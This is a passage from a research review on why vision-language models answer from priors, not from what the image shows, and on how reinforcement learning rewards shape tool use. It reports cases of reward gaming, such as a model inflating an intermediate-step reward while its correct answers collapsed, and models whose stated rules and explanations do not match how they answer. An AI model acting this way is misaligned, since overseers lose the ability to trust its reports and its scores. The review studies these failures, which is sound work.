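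Cheng and colleagues then traced individual questions through both stages for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In by far the largest group of errors, the need probe was right but the model acted against it. They call this the knowing-doing gap. These errors occurred even when the probe's confidence was very high, so they are not just borderline cases. The geometry was similar in the larger Llama-3.1-70B.

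### How much the model knows

"Knowing" is a strong word for what the probe finds, because Cheng and colleagues trained it on the correct labels. It picks out whatever information in the hidden state best predicts need, whether or not the model uses that information. The analysis counts any need the probe can detect as known, and so attributes the failure to the second stage. In arithmetic, the probe may be detecting little more than the length of the problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that surface features reveal difficulty in arithmetic, and that their evidence for the need signal is only correlational.

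As an attempted remedy, they forced a tool call whenever the probe indicated need and blocked it otherwise, using questions held back from the probe's training. On arithmetic, mismatches between whether a tool was needed and whether the model called one fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, they fell from 30.5% to 19.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 28.7% to 15.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Because the probe now determined every tool call, the remaining mismatches are the probe's errors.

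Part of that improvement was possible without self-knowledge. Qwen3-8B needed the calculator on only 14.5% of the arithmetic problems, so never calling it would also have cut disagreement, to about 14.5%. The probe beat this rule by about 5 points. For Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, the same rule would have left disagreement at about 40.6%, and the probe beat it by 26 points. On TruthfulQA, the probe's margins over the rule were about 6 points for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. The hidden states contain information about tool need that the models fail to act on, but how much varies greatly with the model and the task.

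When Cheng and colleagues asked models to state first whether they needed a tool, the answers were only weakly related to actual need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to all 817 factual questions. A model's statement about its own limits can therefore be much less informative than its hidden states. The same may be true of the 91% confidence in VLMBias, which was also self-reported.

### From text to images

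The behavioural findings carry over to images fairly well. Wang and colleagues used a similar definition of need on visual questions and found a similar mismatch, though, like Cheng and colleagues, they tested small open models. The two-stage explanation is much less secure for images, because the probes have only been used on models working on text.

The first stage is likely to fail more often with images, because recognising that the question is difficult takes the same careful look that would answer it. A long chain of sums looks hard before anyone has worked it out, but a five-legged puma looks like any other puma at first glance. In this respect the altered images resemble TruthfulQA, where the wording gives little hint of difficulty and the need probe was weaker. Vo and colleagues found that the image features inside one model separated four-legged from five-legged animals, so the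 detail was available, but this does not show that the model had any internal signal that its answer might be wrong.

Needing a tool also means something different for images than for arithmetic. A calculator solves any arithmetic problem the model enters correctly, so failing without it is a good sign that the model should call it. With images, failing without a tool does not show that the tool would help, as o4-mini's 66 failures on animals show. DeepEyesV2 almost always called tools and Thyme almost never did, but having tools available raised each model's accuracy by less than one point in Wang and colleagues' tests.

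By Cheng and colleagues' criterion, the agent in the taxi case needed its code interpreter, since it gave the wrong answer both times without it. We cannot tell from the published runs whether the model detected this need internally, but the distinction affects how to write a skill. A reminder to use the tool may be enough for an agent that detects the need but fails to act on it. If the agent doesn't detect the need, an instruction to measure when in doubt will not work, and the skill would have to require a measurement for every question about colour.

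## Why does the first impression win when the image says otherwise?

When a model answers that a five-legged puma has four legs, its encoder may have lost the fifth leg, or the model may have encoded the leg and still answered from its prior that pumas have four. Enlarging the legs can supply a detail that the encoder lost, but it may not help if the model already has the detail and answers from its prior anyway. To separate the two explanations, researchers either examine a model's internal features or change one thing in an image and see whether the answer changes.

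### The fifth leg inside one small model

Vo and colleagues, who built the VLMBias test, checked whether LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model with a half-billion-parameter language model, encodes the fifth leg in its internal features. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers like those Cheng and colleagues trained on hidden states. If a probe can tell two kinds of image apart, the difference between them is easy to read from the model's features.

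The experiment used 6,594 generated images of mammals with four or five legs, most for training the classifier and 696 for testing it. The classifier was trained and tested at three points on the path from image to answer. The experiment also included a test on drawings of four or five rectangles, where the model has no usual number to fall back on.

| Source of the answer | Animals | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
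|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's output | 95.26% | 95.98% | 99.42% |
| Probe after the projector | 91.24% | 93.39% | 98.41% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.08% | 95.40% | 100.00% |
| The full model | 49.71% | 41.95% | 65.52% |

The full model answered "four" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. It scored about 50% overall because it was usually right about the animals that did have four legs. Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. The probe on the last layer supports the first half of this, because the difference was still readable there, just before the model produced its answer.

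The rectangles make the second half less certain, because the model got only 65.52% of them right even though the probe read the correct number from its last layer every time. The model therefore fails to use information it holds even when it has no prior to follow, and part of its failure on animals may have the same cause. Cropping the images to the legs also suggests this. It reduced "four" answers for five-legged animals to 78.30%, but accuracy fell too, so the model must have replaced many of those answers with other wrong ones.

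An AI image editor added the fifth leg, so the probe's classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the editing rather than the leg itself. The result also comes from only one model, whose language component is tiny, so it may not carry over to the models people use as agents.

For larger models, Vo and colleagues had to rely on changing the image. When they removed the backgrounds from their altered images, the mean accuracy of five commercial models rose by 21 points to 38.14%, and the share of habitual answers more than halved, to 35.12%. The models could evidently extract more from the images than their first answers suggested. But removing a background also simplifies the picture, so some of the gain may have come from easier perception.

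### Four ears on a rabbit

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) compared models' answers on 554 pairs of images. Each pair has an ordinary picture and an edited copy with an unusual number of some part, such as a rabbit with four ears. Most of the numbers are small, so counting should be easy. The researchers tested 14 open models plus GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, with reasoning switched off and four answer choices per question.

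The models' mean accuracy was 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but those scores use the majority vote of 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score of any model on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. A model can do very well on ordinary pictures by using prior knowledge, such as how many ears a rabbit has.

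On the altered pictures, 39.1% of all answers gave the usual count and 11.4% gave some other wrong number, so the usual count made up 77% of the errors. It would have made up about a third if the models had been guessing randomly among the three wrong options. The pattern was nearly the same when models had to supply the number themselves.

A simple miscount can also produce the usual number, because anyone who overlooks one leg out of five will answer "four". But miscounting alone would not obviously explain why models gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of the images with parts removed, compared with 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that a missing part is easier to overlook, and that models then fall back on the prior. If so, both explanations are partly right, since the prior determines the answer where the visual evidence is weak.

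Further tests suggest that recognising the subject triggers the habitual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the answer does not depend on the animal's name. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy on altered images by 4.3 points, about a tenth of the 42-point gap, though an unblurred wing or hoof still reveals much of what the animal is.

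Alzahrani and colleagues also measured attention, which determines how much each position in a transformer draws on every other. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the position that produces the answer gave the counted parts 35.2% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was 19.6%. The models may err because they attend too little to the evidence, or clearer evidence may both attract more attention and lead to more right answers.

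To test the first possibility, they increased the attention directly. An attention weight is proportional to exp(z), where z scores how relevant one position is to another, so adding log 2 to z doubles the weight before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. With the best of 12 settings for each open model, accuracy on altered images rose by an average of 3.3 points. So the models had some evidence they were not using, but this method recovered little of it.

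It is unclear whether larger models rely less on their priors. In CounterCount, larger models did better on altered images in every open family except Gemma 3. Vo and colleagues found the reverse in the older Qwen2.5-VL family, where the 72B model gave the habitual answer 67.94% of the time and the 7B model 52.56%.

### Blue strawberries

Research on other kinds of altered image has reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave two open models unfinished sentences such as "The wolf is howling at the" and kept those that each model completed as expected ("moon") from text alone. When they added images that contradicted the expected answers, such as a wolf howling at the sun, the share of expected answers fell to 27% in one model and 24% in the other.

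*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency with colours. It tested five small open models on pictures of 469 everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. When asked what colour the object in the picture was, the models gave the visible colour at least 86% of the time. When asked what colour such objects usually are, they were right only 17.7% to 55.7% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture instead.

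Lietzow and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that bring in the prior. Attention heads are units in each layer that move information between positions. The researchers ran each picture with both questions, copied the output of a single head from one run into the other, and recorded how the answer changed. Between 2.5% and 4.8% of the heads had a strong effect. Switching off the heads that promoted the copied answer turned 68% to 96% of the "usual colour" answers into the visible colour, but changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that these models follow the image by default and need a few specialised heads to answer from knowledge.

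The analysis covers only pictures on which the model answered both questions as intended, so it does not show why a model would say "red" when asked about a blue strawberry in a picture. The heads it identifies supply the usual colour when the question asks for it. They may also supply it when the question asks about the picture, but that would need a separate test on the pictures that the models got wrong.

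### When does a model believe the image?

The image usually wins in a broader set of conflicts too. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested eleven open models on strange scenes, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder where the model expects a parrot. The answer matched the image in 64% to 82% of conflicts, depending on the model. They then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted this formula:

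log(P / (1 − P)) = a × log τ − b × π + c

P is the probability that the model answers from the image rather than from its prior. The clarity τ is 1 for an undamaged image and 1/(1 + σ²) for one blurred with a radius of σ pixels. The prior strength π is how strongly the model prefers the expected answer when it gets no image. The constants a and b measure how much clarity and the prior affect P.

Both constants were clearly positive in ten of the eleven models, so the image wins more often when it is clear and the prior is weak. For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31, so a blur of 5 pixels changes the left-hand side by 0.31 × log(1/26), or about −1.0. If a clean image wins 73% of the time, that blur lowers its chance to roughly 50%. Clarity also mattered in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

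This helps reconcile the results for the strawberries and the rabbits. A blue strawberry is blue all over, so many patches of the image show the unusual color. A rabbit's fifth leg takes up few patches, and the model has to distinguish it from four similar legs. The visual evidence is stronger for the strawberry, so a model that combines the image with its prior could follow the image for the strawberry and the prior for the rabbit. But clarity and prior strength together explain only 3% to 10% of the variation between individual conflicts, so the formula cannot predict a particular answer. A direct test would vary the size of the altered detail and the strength of the prior on the same models.

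Studies disagree about whether cropping helps. Vo and colleagues argue from their background experiment that accurate cropping would improve counting substantially. Vankadaru and DuTell found that cropping to the unexpected object made eight of nine models follow the image less often. Sharpening the object didn't help, but restoring it on a heavily blurred image helped all nine models, by 10 to 35 points.

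The tasks probably explain much of this. Cropping may reveal more detail in a stripe on a small logo, but cropping to an eagle that already fills part of the picture adds little detail and cuts out the pirate around it. An agent also has an advantage over the models in this experiment because it sees both the crop and the original image. Still, these results suggest that a crop helps most when the detail was hard to see in the original image.

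### Stated rules and actual answers

A user might try to find out which explanation applies by asking the model how it reached its answer. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge colours the way they say they do. The researchers coloured between 0% and 100% of the pixels inside line drawings of objects and abstract shapes. Five models stated what share of an object's pixels must be red before they would call it red, and also named the colour of the object in the image. A model broke its own rule if, for example, it set the threshold at 50% but called an apple red when only 20% of its pixels were red.

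GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases on objects with a strong colour prior. In one published response, it set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as predominantly white, and answered "red". All five models followed their rules less well on familiar objects than on abstract shapes, even among drawings with similar amounts of colour.

The clearest sign of a prior comes from drawings with no colour. Four of the five models still named a colour for 15% to 25% of the objects, and Nemitz and colleagues attribute these answers to the objects' usual colours. The fifth model, Claude Opus 4.6, never did this, and neither did the 173 human participants. The models did not invent colours for abstract shapes.

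The rule-breaking at higher levels of colour is harder to attribute to a prior for a particular colour, because models also broke their rules on objects in the wrong colour. An expectation that strawberries are red cannot explain why a model would call a mostly white strawberry with some blue on it blue. Perhaps recognising a familiar object makes a model treat the white as uncoloured paper. Ignoring the white is a reasonable way to describe a half-finished drawing in ordinary English, but it is not the rule the models stated.

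The stated rules were also unstable. Qwen3.5-9B gave a threshold of about 30% when shown an uncoloured object and more than 60% when shown a fully coloured one. It seems to have produced a rule to suit each picture. Misjudging the amount of colour cannot fully explain the violations, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the amount closely when asked.

People were not especially accurate about their own rules. On average, those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings said 60%, but they switched to naming the colour at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues attribute this to people overestimating how much of a picture a colour covers. In the earlier research they cite, people overestimated by 10% to 20%, which would explain only part of the gap. Unlike models' answers, people's answers did not depend on whether the drawing showed a familiar object.

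A model can also describe the evidence correctly and then ignore it, even when no obvious prior explains its answer. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions like "What color is the car?" about 457 photographs in which several things fitted the description. All five gave a single answer at least 95.8% of the time. When they had to list the candidates first, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell to 10%, but the other four still gave a single answer in 49% to 85% of cases. Some of those answers may be sensible guesses about which car the user meant, but a correct list did not ensure that the answer took account of it.

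A model's explanation of how it judged a colour is therefore weak evidence of how it did so. If an agent writes that the pixel values confirmed its answer, a reader should check the values against the answer and not assume that different values would have changed the answer.

### The newest models

The strongest models of late 2026 make few mistakes on simple visual questions, and most of those mistakes appear to be perceptual. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers to misperception, and 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting the questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about scenes, attributes 53% of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning. Most of the remaining failures involved inferring something the image did not directly show.

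These percentages do not measure how often the encoder missed the detail. The labels are based on wrong answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer whether it failed to register a leg or registered it and overrode it. Most of the questions also do not use images that contradict a familiar expectation, so priors have fewer chances to cause errors than they do in CounterCount.

How the errors vary across repeated attempts is more informative. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated from these runs that the five best models would solve every family of four variants at least once in 16 attempts, four per variant. The chance of getting all 16 right averaged 85.8%. When a model reads an image correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the visual evidence is probably near the limit of what it can make out. In VLMBias, by contrast, models tended to repeat the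 same wrong answer, as expected from a strong prior. The comparison is loose, because the models differ and some of Kelly and colleagues' questions have no image.

The newest models also struggle on tasks where a prior offers little help. After Su and colleagues removed questions that models could answer from the text alone, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 27.5% of the counting questions in three tries, compared with 65.4% of the colour questions.

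### Does the taxi error fit?

The agent answered "red" about the taxi in both published runs without a skill. A prior would produce this consistency, but a perceptual error can also repeat, and two runs are few.

If much of the taxi was red, the model may have expected the smaller area behind the word "GOOD" to be red too. Something similar happened on the patterned grids in VLMBias, where 56.02% of the models' wrong answers matched the surrounding pattern. A prior about taxis is not an obvious source of the answer, because people in many countries would expect a taxi to be yellow or black, although Hong Kong's urban taxis are red. Nothing about the word "GOOD" suggests red either.

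A perception error would explain the answer at least as well. The area was small, and the only measurement that was clearly purple was also dark, so the encoder may have captured the colour poorly. The model may also have looked at the wrong "GOOD". One of Kelly and colleagues' questions also requires finding the right text and identifying its colour. It asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and models from several companies failed it.

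A few extra runs would help narrow down the cause. If the model answered "red" without the image, that would point to a prior about taxis or to the question's wording. If repainting the rest of the taxi green in the image changed the answer, the model was relying on the surroundings or reading the wrong word. If it answered "purple" when given an enlarged crop of the right area, without instructions on judging colour, the original view was probably too poor or the model had been looking in the wrong place. The published case includes none of these runs, so it does not settle why the agent answered "red".

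## Does training teach models to answer without tools?

Training may be part of why models answer at first glance. After a model has learned to imitate worked examples, developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward attempts more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Several groups have seen tool use fall during such training, while others have seen it stay high or rise. Nearly all of them trained open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to large commercial models.

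### How an outcome-only reward can discourage tools

Most of these groups used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) or a close variant. The model makes a group of runs on the same question. If rᵢ is the reward of run i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the run's score, called its advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

Training then raises the probability of the words and tool calls in runs with a positive advantage and lowers it in runs with a negative one. If the runs are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

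Suppose a model makes eight runs on one question, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It answers directly in six runs and gets five right. It calls a tool in the other two and gets one right. The mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each run's score is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so a right run scores (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58 and a wrong one scores −1.73. The direct runs average +0.19 and the tool runs −0.58, so training makes direct answers more likely.

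This would happen even if the model could reach 95% accuracy with the tool after some practice, because the rewards reflect only how well it uses the tool now. The shift also reinforces itself. When a model calls a tool in 25% of its runs, about 10% of groups of eight runs contain no tool call (0.75⁸). When the rate has dropped to 2%, about 85% of groups contain none (0.98⁸), and the model cannot learn from those groups that a tool would have helped.

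The formula treats tool runs and direct answers alike. If both tool runs had been right and only four of the six direct runs, the averages would have been +0.58 for tools and −0.19 for direct answers. But tools tend to start at a disadvantage. Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToolVision* that a small model can write faulty code, the code can fail to run, or the model can misread the result. Any of these can make the model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly without tools.

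### The decline in tool use

In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) further trained Mini-o3, an open model already trained to zoom in on parts of an image. They used 1,200 questions about the three-dimensional layout of scenes, such as which of two objects is higher. The model's accuracy on the 5,250 questions of the 3DSRBench benchmark rose from 54.5% to 59.2%, while the share of runs with at least one tool call dropped from about 20% to about 2% within 80 training steps.

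One rival explanation is that the original form of GRPO can favour short runs, and runs that use tools are long. Kim and colleagues therefore used a version that weights all tokens equally, and they excluded runs that exceeded the turn limit instead of counting them as failures, but tool use still collapsed. It also collapsed, from a starting rate of about 40%, when they trained on a different set of 6,000 questions, so the small training set does not explain the result. The zoom tool does not explain it either, because tool use also declined in a different agent that answered questions about medical images with tools for reading text, detecting objects and marking regions. These tests make the rival explanations less likely, but they do not show that the mechanism in the worked example is the cause, and Kim and colleagues present their own account of it as a hypothesis.

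Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PyVision-RL*, call the decline "interaction collapse". Their model writes Python code to process images. When they trained it without a reward for tool use, the average number of tool calls fell quickly and settled at a low level. Mao and colleagues saw tool calls fall to zero when they rewarded only the outcome. The total reward kept rising, but they do not report that model's accuracy.

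Training does not always reduce tool use. *Act Wisely* reports a tool-call rate of 98% for a model trained with standard GRPO. This may be because more than a third of the model's training questions were oriented towards web search, and a model can rarely answer such questions by looking harder at the picture. In *Learning to Use Tools* (2026), reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle raised a text-only model's average from less than one tool call per run to about one, and its accuracy rose too. The formula predicts this increase in tool use when runs with tools succeed more often than runs without them.

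### Does losing tool use matter if accuracy rises?

A decline in tool use could be a sign of progress, because a model that answers correctly without tools is faster and uses less compute. Kim and colleagues trained four more versions of their agent to see what the tools had contributed.

| Training | Runs with a tool call, start to end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 20% to 2% | 59.2% |
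| Outcome-only reward, tools banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for right answers reached with a tool | 20% to 100% | 59.9% |
| Extra exploration | 20% to 3% | 62.9% |
| Extra exploration, tools banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The exploration term rewards the model for less predictable word choices, so that it keeps trying different lines of reasoning and different crops. It helped only when tools were available, and using it for only the first 60 steps gave nearly the full benefit (62.5%). Kim and colleagues compare tools to scaffolding, which helps the model learn to see and can then be removed. The five-point gap between exploring with and without tools supports this. The 1.1-point drop from banning tools under the plain reward is weaker evidence, because Kim and colleagues report one figure per method and repeated training runs might differ by that much.

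Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, also found that training mostly improves what a model can do unaided. They tested two models at 21 points during training, each time with and without a zoom tool, and split the change in accuracy into two parts:

change with tools available = change without tools + change in the gap between the two

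Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. With tools, it corrects 5 of its 40 wrong answers but spoils 7 of its 60 right ones, for a total of 58. After training, it answers 70 correctly without tools. With tools, it corrects 5 wrong answers and spoils 4 right ones, for a total of 71. Of the 13-point gain, 10 points come from better answers without tools and 3 from spoiling fewer right answers. The number of corrected answers stays the same. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the reported pattern, in which most of the gain was unaided ability, training made tools less harmful, and the models made limited progress in using tools to correct mistakes. The results in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* are consistent with this pattern.

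So losing tool use may lower accuracy only slightly if the tools weren't correcting many answers. The loss matters more on questions about small details. The objects in 3DSRBench come in all sizes, and its questions often depend on the whole scene, whereas V\* asks about tiny things in large images. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model in different ways on the same data and tested each version on V\*. The version trained to reason only in text scored 85.3%, and the version trained to choose between answering directly and zooming in scored 90.1%. A question about the colour behind one word on a distant taxi is much closer to V\* than to 3DSRBench. A direct answer also leaves the user no crop or measurement to inspect.

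### Paying for every call

The simplest remedy is to reward tool use. Zhao and colleagues add 0.1 for each tool call, but only when the final answer is right:

reward = 1 + 0.1 × (number of tool calls) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

They ran the training with and without the bonus and compared average accuracy on seven benchmarks. The model trained with the bonus scored slightly lower at first, but higher after about 500 of the 700 training steps. This fits the idea that models benefit from tools only after practice, and it suggests that a shorter experiment would have led to the opposite conclusion.

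The bonus can also penalize correct answers. Suppose four runs are all correct and make 0, 1, 3 and 4 calls. Their rewards are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.2. Zhao and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct answer with no calls scores −0.2 and becomes less likely. They reduce the problem by training on the groups whose rewards vary most, which usually contain both wrong and right answers.

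The extra calls make users wait longer. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) timed the released PyVision-RL model on three benchmarks of detailed images. It made about three calls and took 14 to 23 seconds per question. Their own agent was more accurate and took 5 to 10 seconds.

With Kim and colleagues' bonus, the model used tools in 100% of runs, but its accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than with the outcome-only reward. It made roughly three times as many crops per question as the model trained without the bonus, but the crops overlapped just as much, so it was mostly looking at the same places again. On a second test of depth perception, accuracy fell from 77.6% before training to 74.5% with the bonus and 76.7% with the outcome-only reward.

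### Calling tools when they are not needed

Unnecessary tool calls can cause wrong answers as well as waste time. Ma and colleagues, who developed the adaptive model AutoTool, describe a question about where a person stands in relation to a car. DeepEyes, an earlier model trained with a bonus for successful tool use, zoomed in on the car alone, which cut the person out of view, and answered wrongly.

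Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, measured how often tool calls help or hurt by making an agent built on Qwen3-VL-30B answer just before and just after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time, a net gain of about 2 right answers per 100 calls. The other 78.3% of calls did not change whether the answer was right. Some of those may still have been useful as checks, and a crop may only help several steps later. But many were dispensable, since average accuracy held up when Liu and colleagues added a small classifier that blocked calls unlikely to help, cutting calls per question from 2.73 to 1.02.

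Developers can also discourage needless calls during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each call, but in GRPO the effect of the penalty depends on the other runs in the group. Suppose the penalty is 0.05. In the group from the worked example, where σ is 0.433, one more call lowers a run's score by roughly 0.05/0.433, or 0.12, which is small compared with the difference of 2.31 between right and wrong answers. Now suppose all eight runs are right, four with one call and four with none. The rewards are 0.95 and 1, σ is only 0.025, and the scores are −1 and +1. The same penalty now lowers a run's score by 2, and a penalty of 0.5 would lower it by the same amount.

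*Act Wisely* and Peng and colleagues deal with this by scoring accuracy and tool use separately and adding the results. When Peng and colleagues instead combined everything into a single GRPO score, accuracy on V\* fell to 62.8%, below the model's 71.7% before reinforcement learning. That version also lacked a safeguard against very small values of σ, so combining the scores may not be the only reason for the drop.

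*Act Wisely* compares tool use only among runs that reached the right answer. Each of these runs gets an efficiency reward of 1/(T + 1), where T is its number of tool calls, so a run with no calls gets 1 and a run with three gets 0.25. Wrong answers get no efficiency reward. The trained model, Metis, called tools as little as 2% of the time, compared with 98% under standard GRPO, and scored 91.1% on V\* instead of 88.7%. But raising the weight on efficiency from 0.15 to 0.20 lowered the V\* score to 87.4%. In the Beacon experiments, Metis also called tools almost as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so the 2% figure doesn't mean it had learned when it needs a tool.

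For the first 60 of 80 training steps, AutoTool uses bonuses to keep direct answers and tool runs at about half each, then lets the model choose freely. Without this balancing, the model shifted to direct answers early on and scored 84.3% on V\* instead of 90.1%. Training with balancing took 35.8 hours, compared with 44.9 for DeepEyes. On a test of whether models report objects that are not there, AutoTool answered in 36% to 45% less time. The model still needed practice with tools before it could choose well, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

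### Rewarding only the calls that help

A more precise reward would favour tool calls only on questions where they help. Mao and colleagues identify these questions before reinforcement learning begins. Their model attempts each question 16 times without tools. If it gets no more than eight right, it tries eight more times with tools available. If at least two of those eight runs succeed with a tool and at most one succeeds without, a right answer reached with a tool earns a bonus of 0.5. The bonus is 0.2 when the evidence of benefit is weaker, and there is no bonus for questions that the model usually answers unaided.

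They also match the earlier imitation stage to the model's ability. A strong model can often crop the right spot by guessing its coordinates, but a small model that copies this habit misses the target. In their experiment, imitating a strong model's runs lowered accuracy on V\* from 77.5% to 59.7%. They therefore kept only example runs whose steps helped a committee of eight models, some as small as the learner. Imitating these runs left accuracy almost unchanged, at 77.0%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 85.9%.

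A version that gave every question the same bonus of 0.2 did worse on all nine benchmarks and scored 77.0% on V\*. That supports targeting the bonus, but the uniform version also gave a smaller bonus on the questions where tools helped most, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targeting. The method needs up to 24 extra runs per question. Its labels also stay fixed while the model improves, so a question that needed a tool at the start may not need one later.

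Other methods score each call individually. *TACO* (2026) rewards a call according to whether it helped or hurt the final answer. Peng and colleagues object that a call can help for reasons unrelated to what it returned. They look at the probability the model gives to the correct answer in three situations: if it answers immediately, if it gets the crop it asked for, and if it gets random patches of the same size. Call these probabilities U(now), U(crop) and U(random). Then

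need = U(crop) − U(now)

use = U(crop) − U(random)

A call passes only if both differences exceed a small threshold. On runs with a right answer, calls that pass earn a bonus, and each call that doesn't pass is penalized 0.05. The table compares this reward with others that Peng and colleagues used to train the same starting model on the same questions with the same training budget. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

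| Training | Accuracy on V\* | Calls per question | Calls that fail the test | Calls per question that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% | 0.32 |
| Outcome-only reward | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% | 0.33 |
| Reward in the style of *TACO* | 85.1% | 2.45 | 62.9% | 0.91 |
| Reward for need and use | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% | 1.22 |

The last model made about as many calls as the one trained on outcomes alone but was 9.4 points more accurate. Its advantage was largest, at 15.8 points, on the third of the questions with the smallest targets, where crops should help most. The low failure rate is less impressive because Peng and colleagues measured it with the same test they used as the reward.

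This reward also has drawbacks. Each call in a correct run requires five extra probability estimates during training. The test works only for crops, because a random patch is an obvious substitute for a crop, but there is no equivalent yet for a measured colour value. A call that only confirms an answer the model was already sure of counts as a failure, even though it may have been a real check.

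Rewarding intermediate steps can also backfire. In *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026), one model earned extra reward for stating an appropriate goal for a tool call, whatever the call returned. Late in training, this extra reward kept rising while the model's reward for right answers collapsed.

In *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) change which questions the model trains on instead of adding special rewards. They stop a run partway and let the model finish it four times with a tool's result and four times without. If the result raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they count the question as one that a tool can repair. Half of their training questions are of this kind, and a quarter are ones where tools do harm. On these questions, tool runs and direct runs tend to differ in success, so even with a reward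 based only on outcomes, GRPO's comparison within each group pushes the model toward tools where they help and away from them where they do harm. Updating the mix during training adds less than 4% overhead to generating runs, though sorting the questions at the start takes many additional runs. Cui and colleagues report better results than competing tool-using models across a range of benchmarks.

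### Does outcome-only reward also produce calls that are ignored?

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, the causal audit that swaps returned crops for irrelevant ones, proposes that an outcome-only reward also leads models to call tools and ignore the results. In the worked example, a run with a correct answer scores +0.58 whether its tool call supplied the answer or made no difference. Training then makes every step of that run more likely, including a useless call. The audit does not test this explanation by training matched models with different rewards.

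If a model ignores what a tool returns, its runs with the tool should be right about as often as its runs without it, so both should earn the same advantage on average. An outcome-only reward would then not systematically increase or reduce useless calls. Useless calls could still spread by chance if they occur in runs that succeed for other reasons. Cui and colleagues argue that this happens on questions where the outcome depends on reasoning rather than on seeing more.

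Peng and colleagues' experiment is a closer test, though they designed it to evaluate their own reward. Training with the outcome-only reward slightly lowered the share of calls that failed their test, from 88.2% to 82.1%. Per question, failed calls fell from 2.36 to 1.51, while passing calls stayed at about a third of a call. The outcome-only reward therefore removed some useless calls but left most of them. A comparison that does not rely on their pass-or-fail test gave a consistent result. Getting the real crop instead of a random patch on the first call raised accuracy by 1.6 points before outcome-only training and 1.7 points after it. After training with the reward for need and use, it raised accuracy by 11.0 points.

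This counts against the idea that outcome-only reward creates ignored calls, but only for one starting model. That model's share of ignored calls was already 88.2%, which left little room for it to rise. Mini-o3, also trained with an outcome-only reward, had a failure rate of 40.7% on the same benchmark, so the reward alone does not determine how many calls are useless. A better test would be to take a model that uses most of its tool results, train it on outcomes alone, and see whether it begins to ignore those results.

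## Does it help to tell a model to look again?

Few people who use a vision-language model can retrain it, but anyone can add a sentence to the prompt. Researchers have tried many such sentences, mostly on models without tools, so their results show whether answers improve but are weaker evidence of whether an agent would call a tool.

### Asking for more care

Vo and colleagues tried two general instructions on VLMBias, their test of familiar things with one detail changed. One, given before the question, was to set aside prior knowledge and answer only from what is visible. The other, given after the model had answered, was to double-check. Mean accuracy across five models rose from 17.05% by 1.87 points with the first instruction and 2.70 points with the second, so double-checking corrected, on balance, about 3% of the wrong answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained the most from double-checking,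 4.27 points. o4-mini gained 0.36 points, less than its accuracy typically varied between runs.

A person who double-checks looks at the picture again. The follow-up message to the model changes the text T in the formula for the probability of an answer, but the visual tokens V stay the same. The text now also contains the first answer, which may bias the second towards it.

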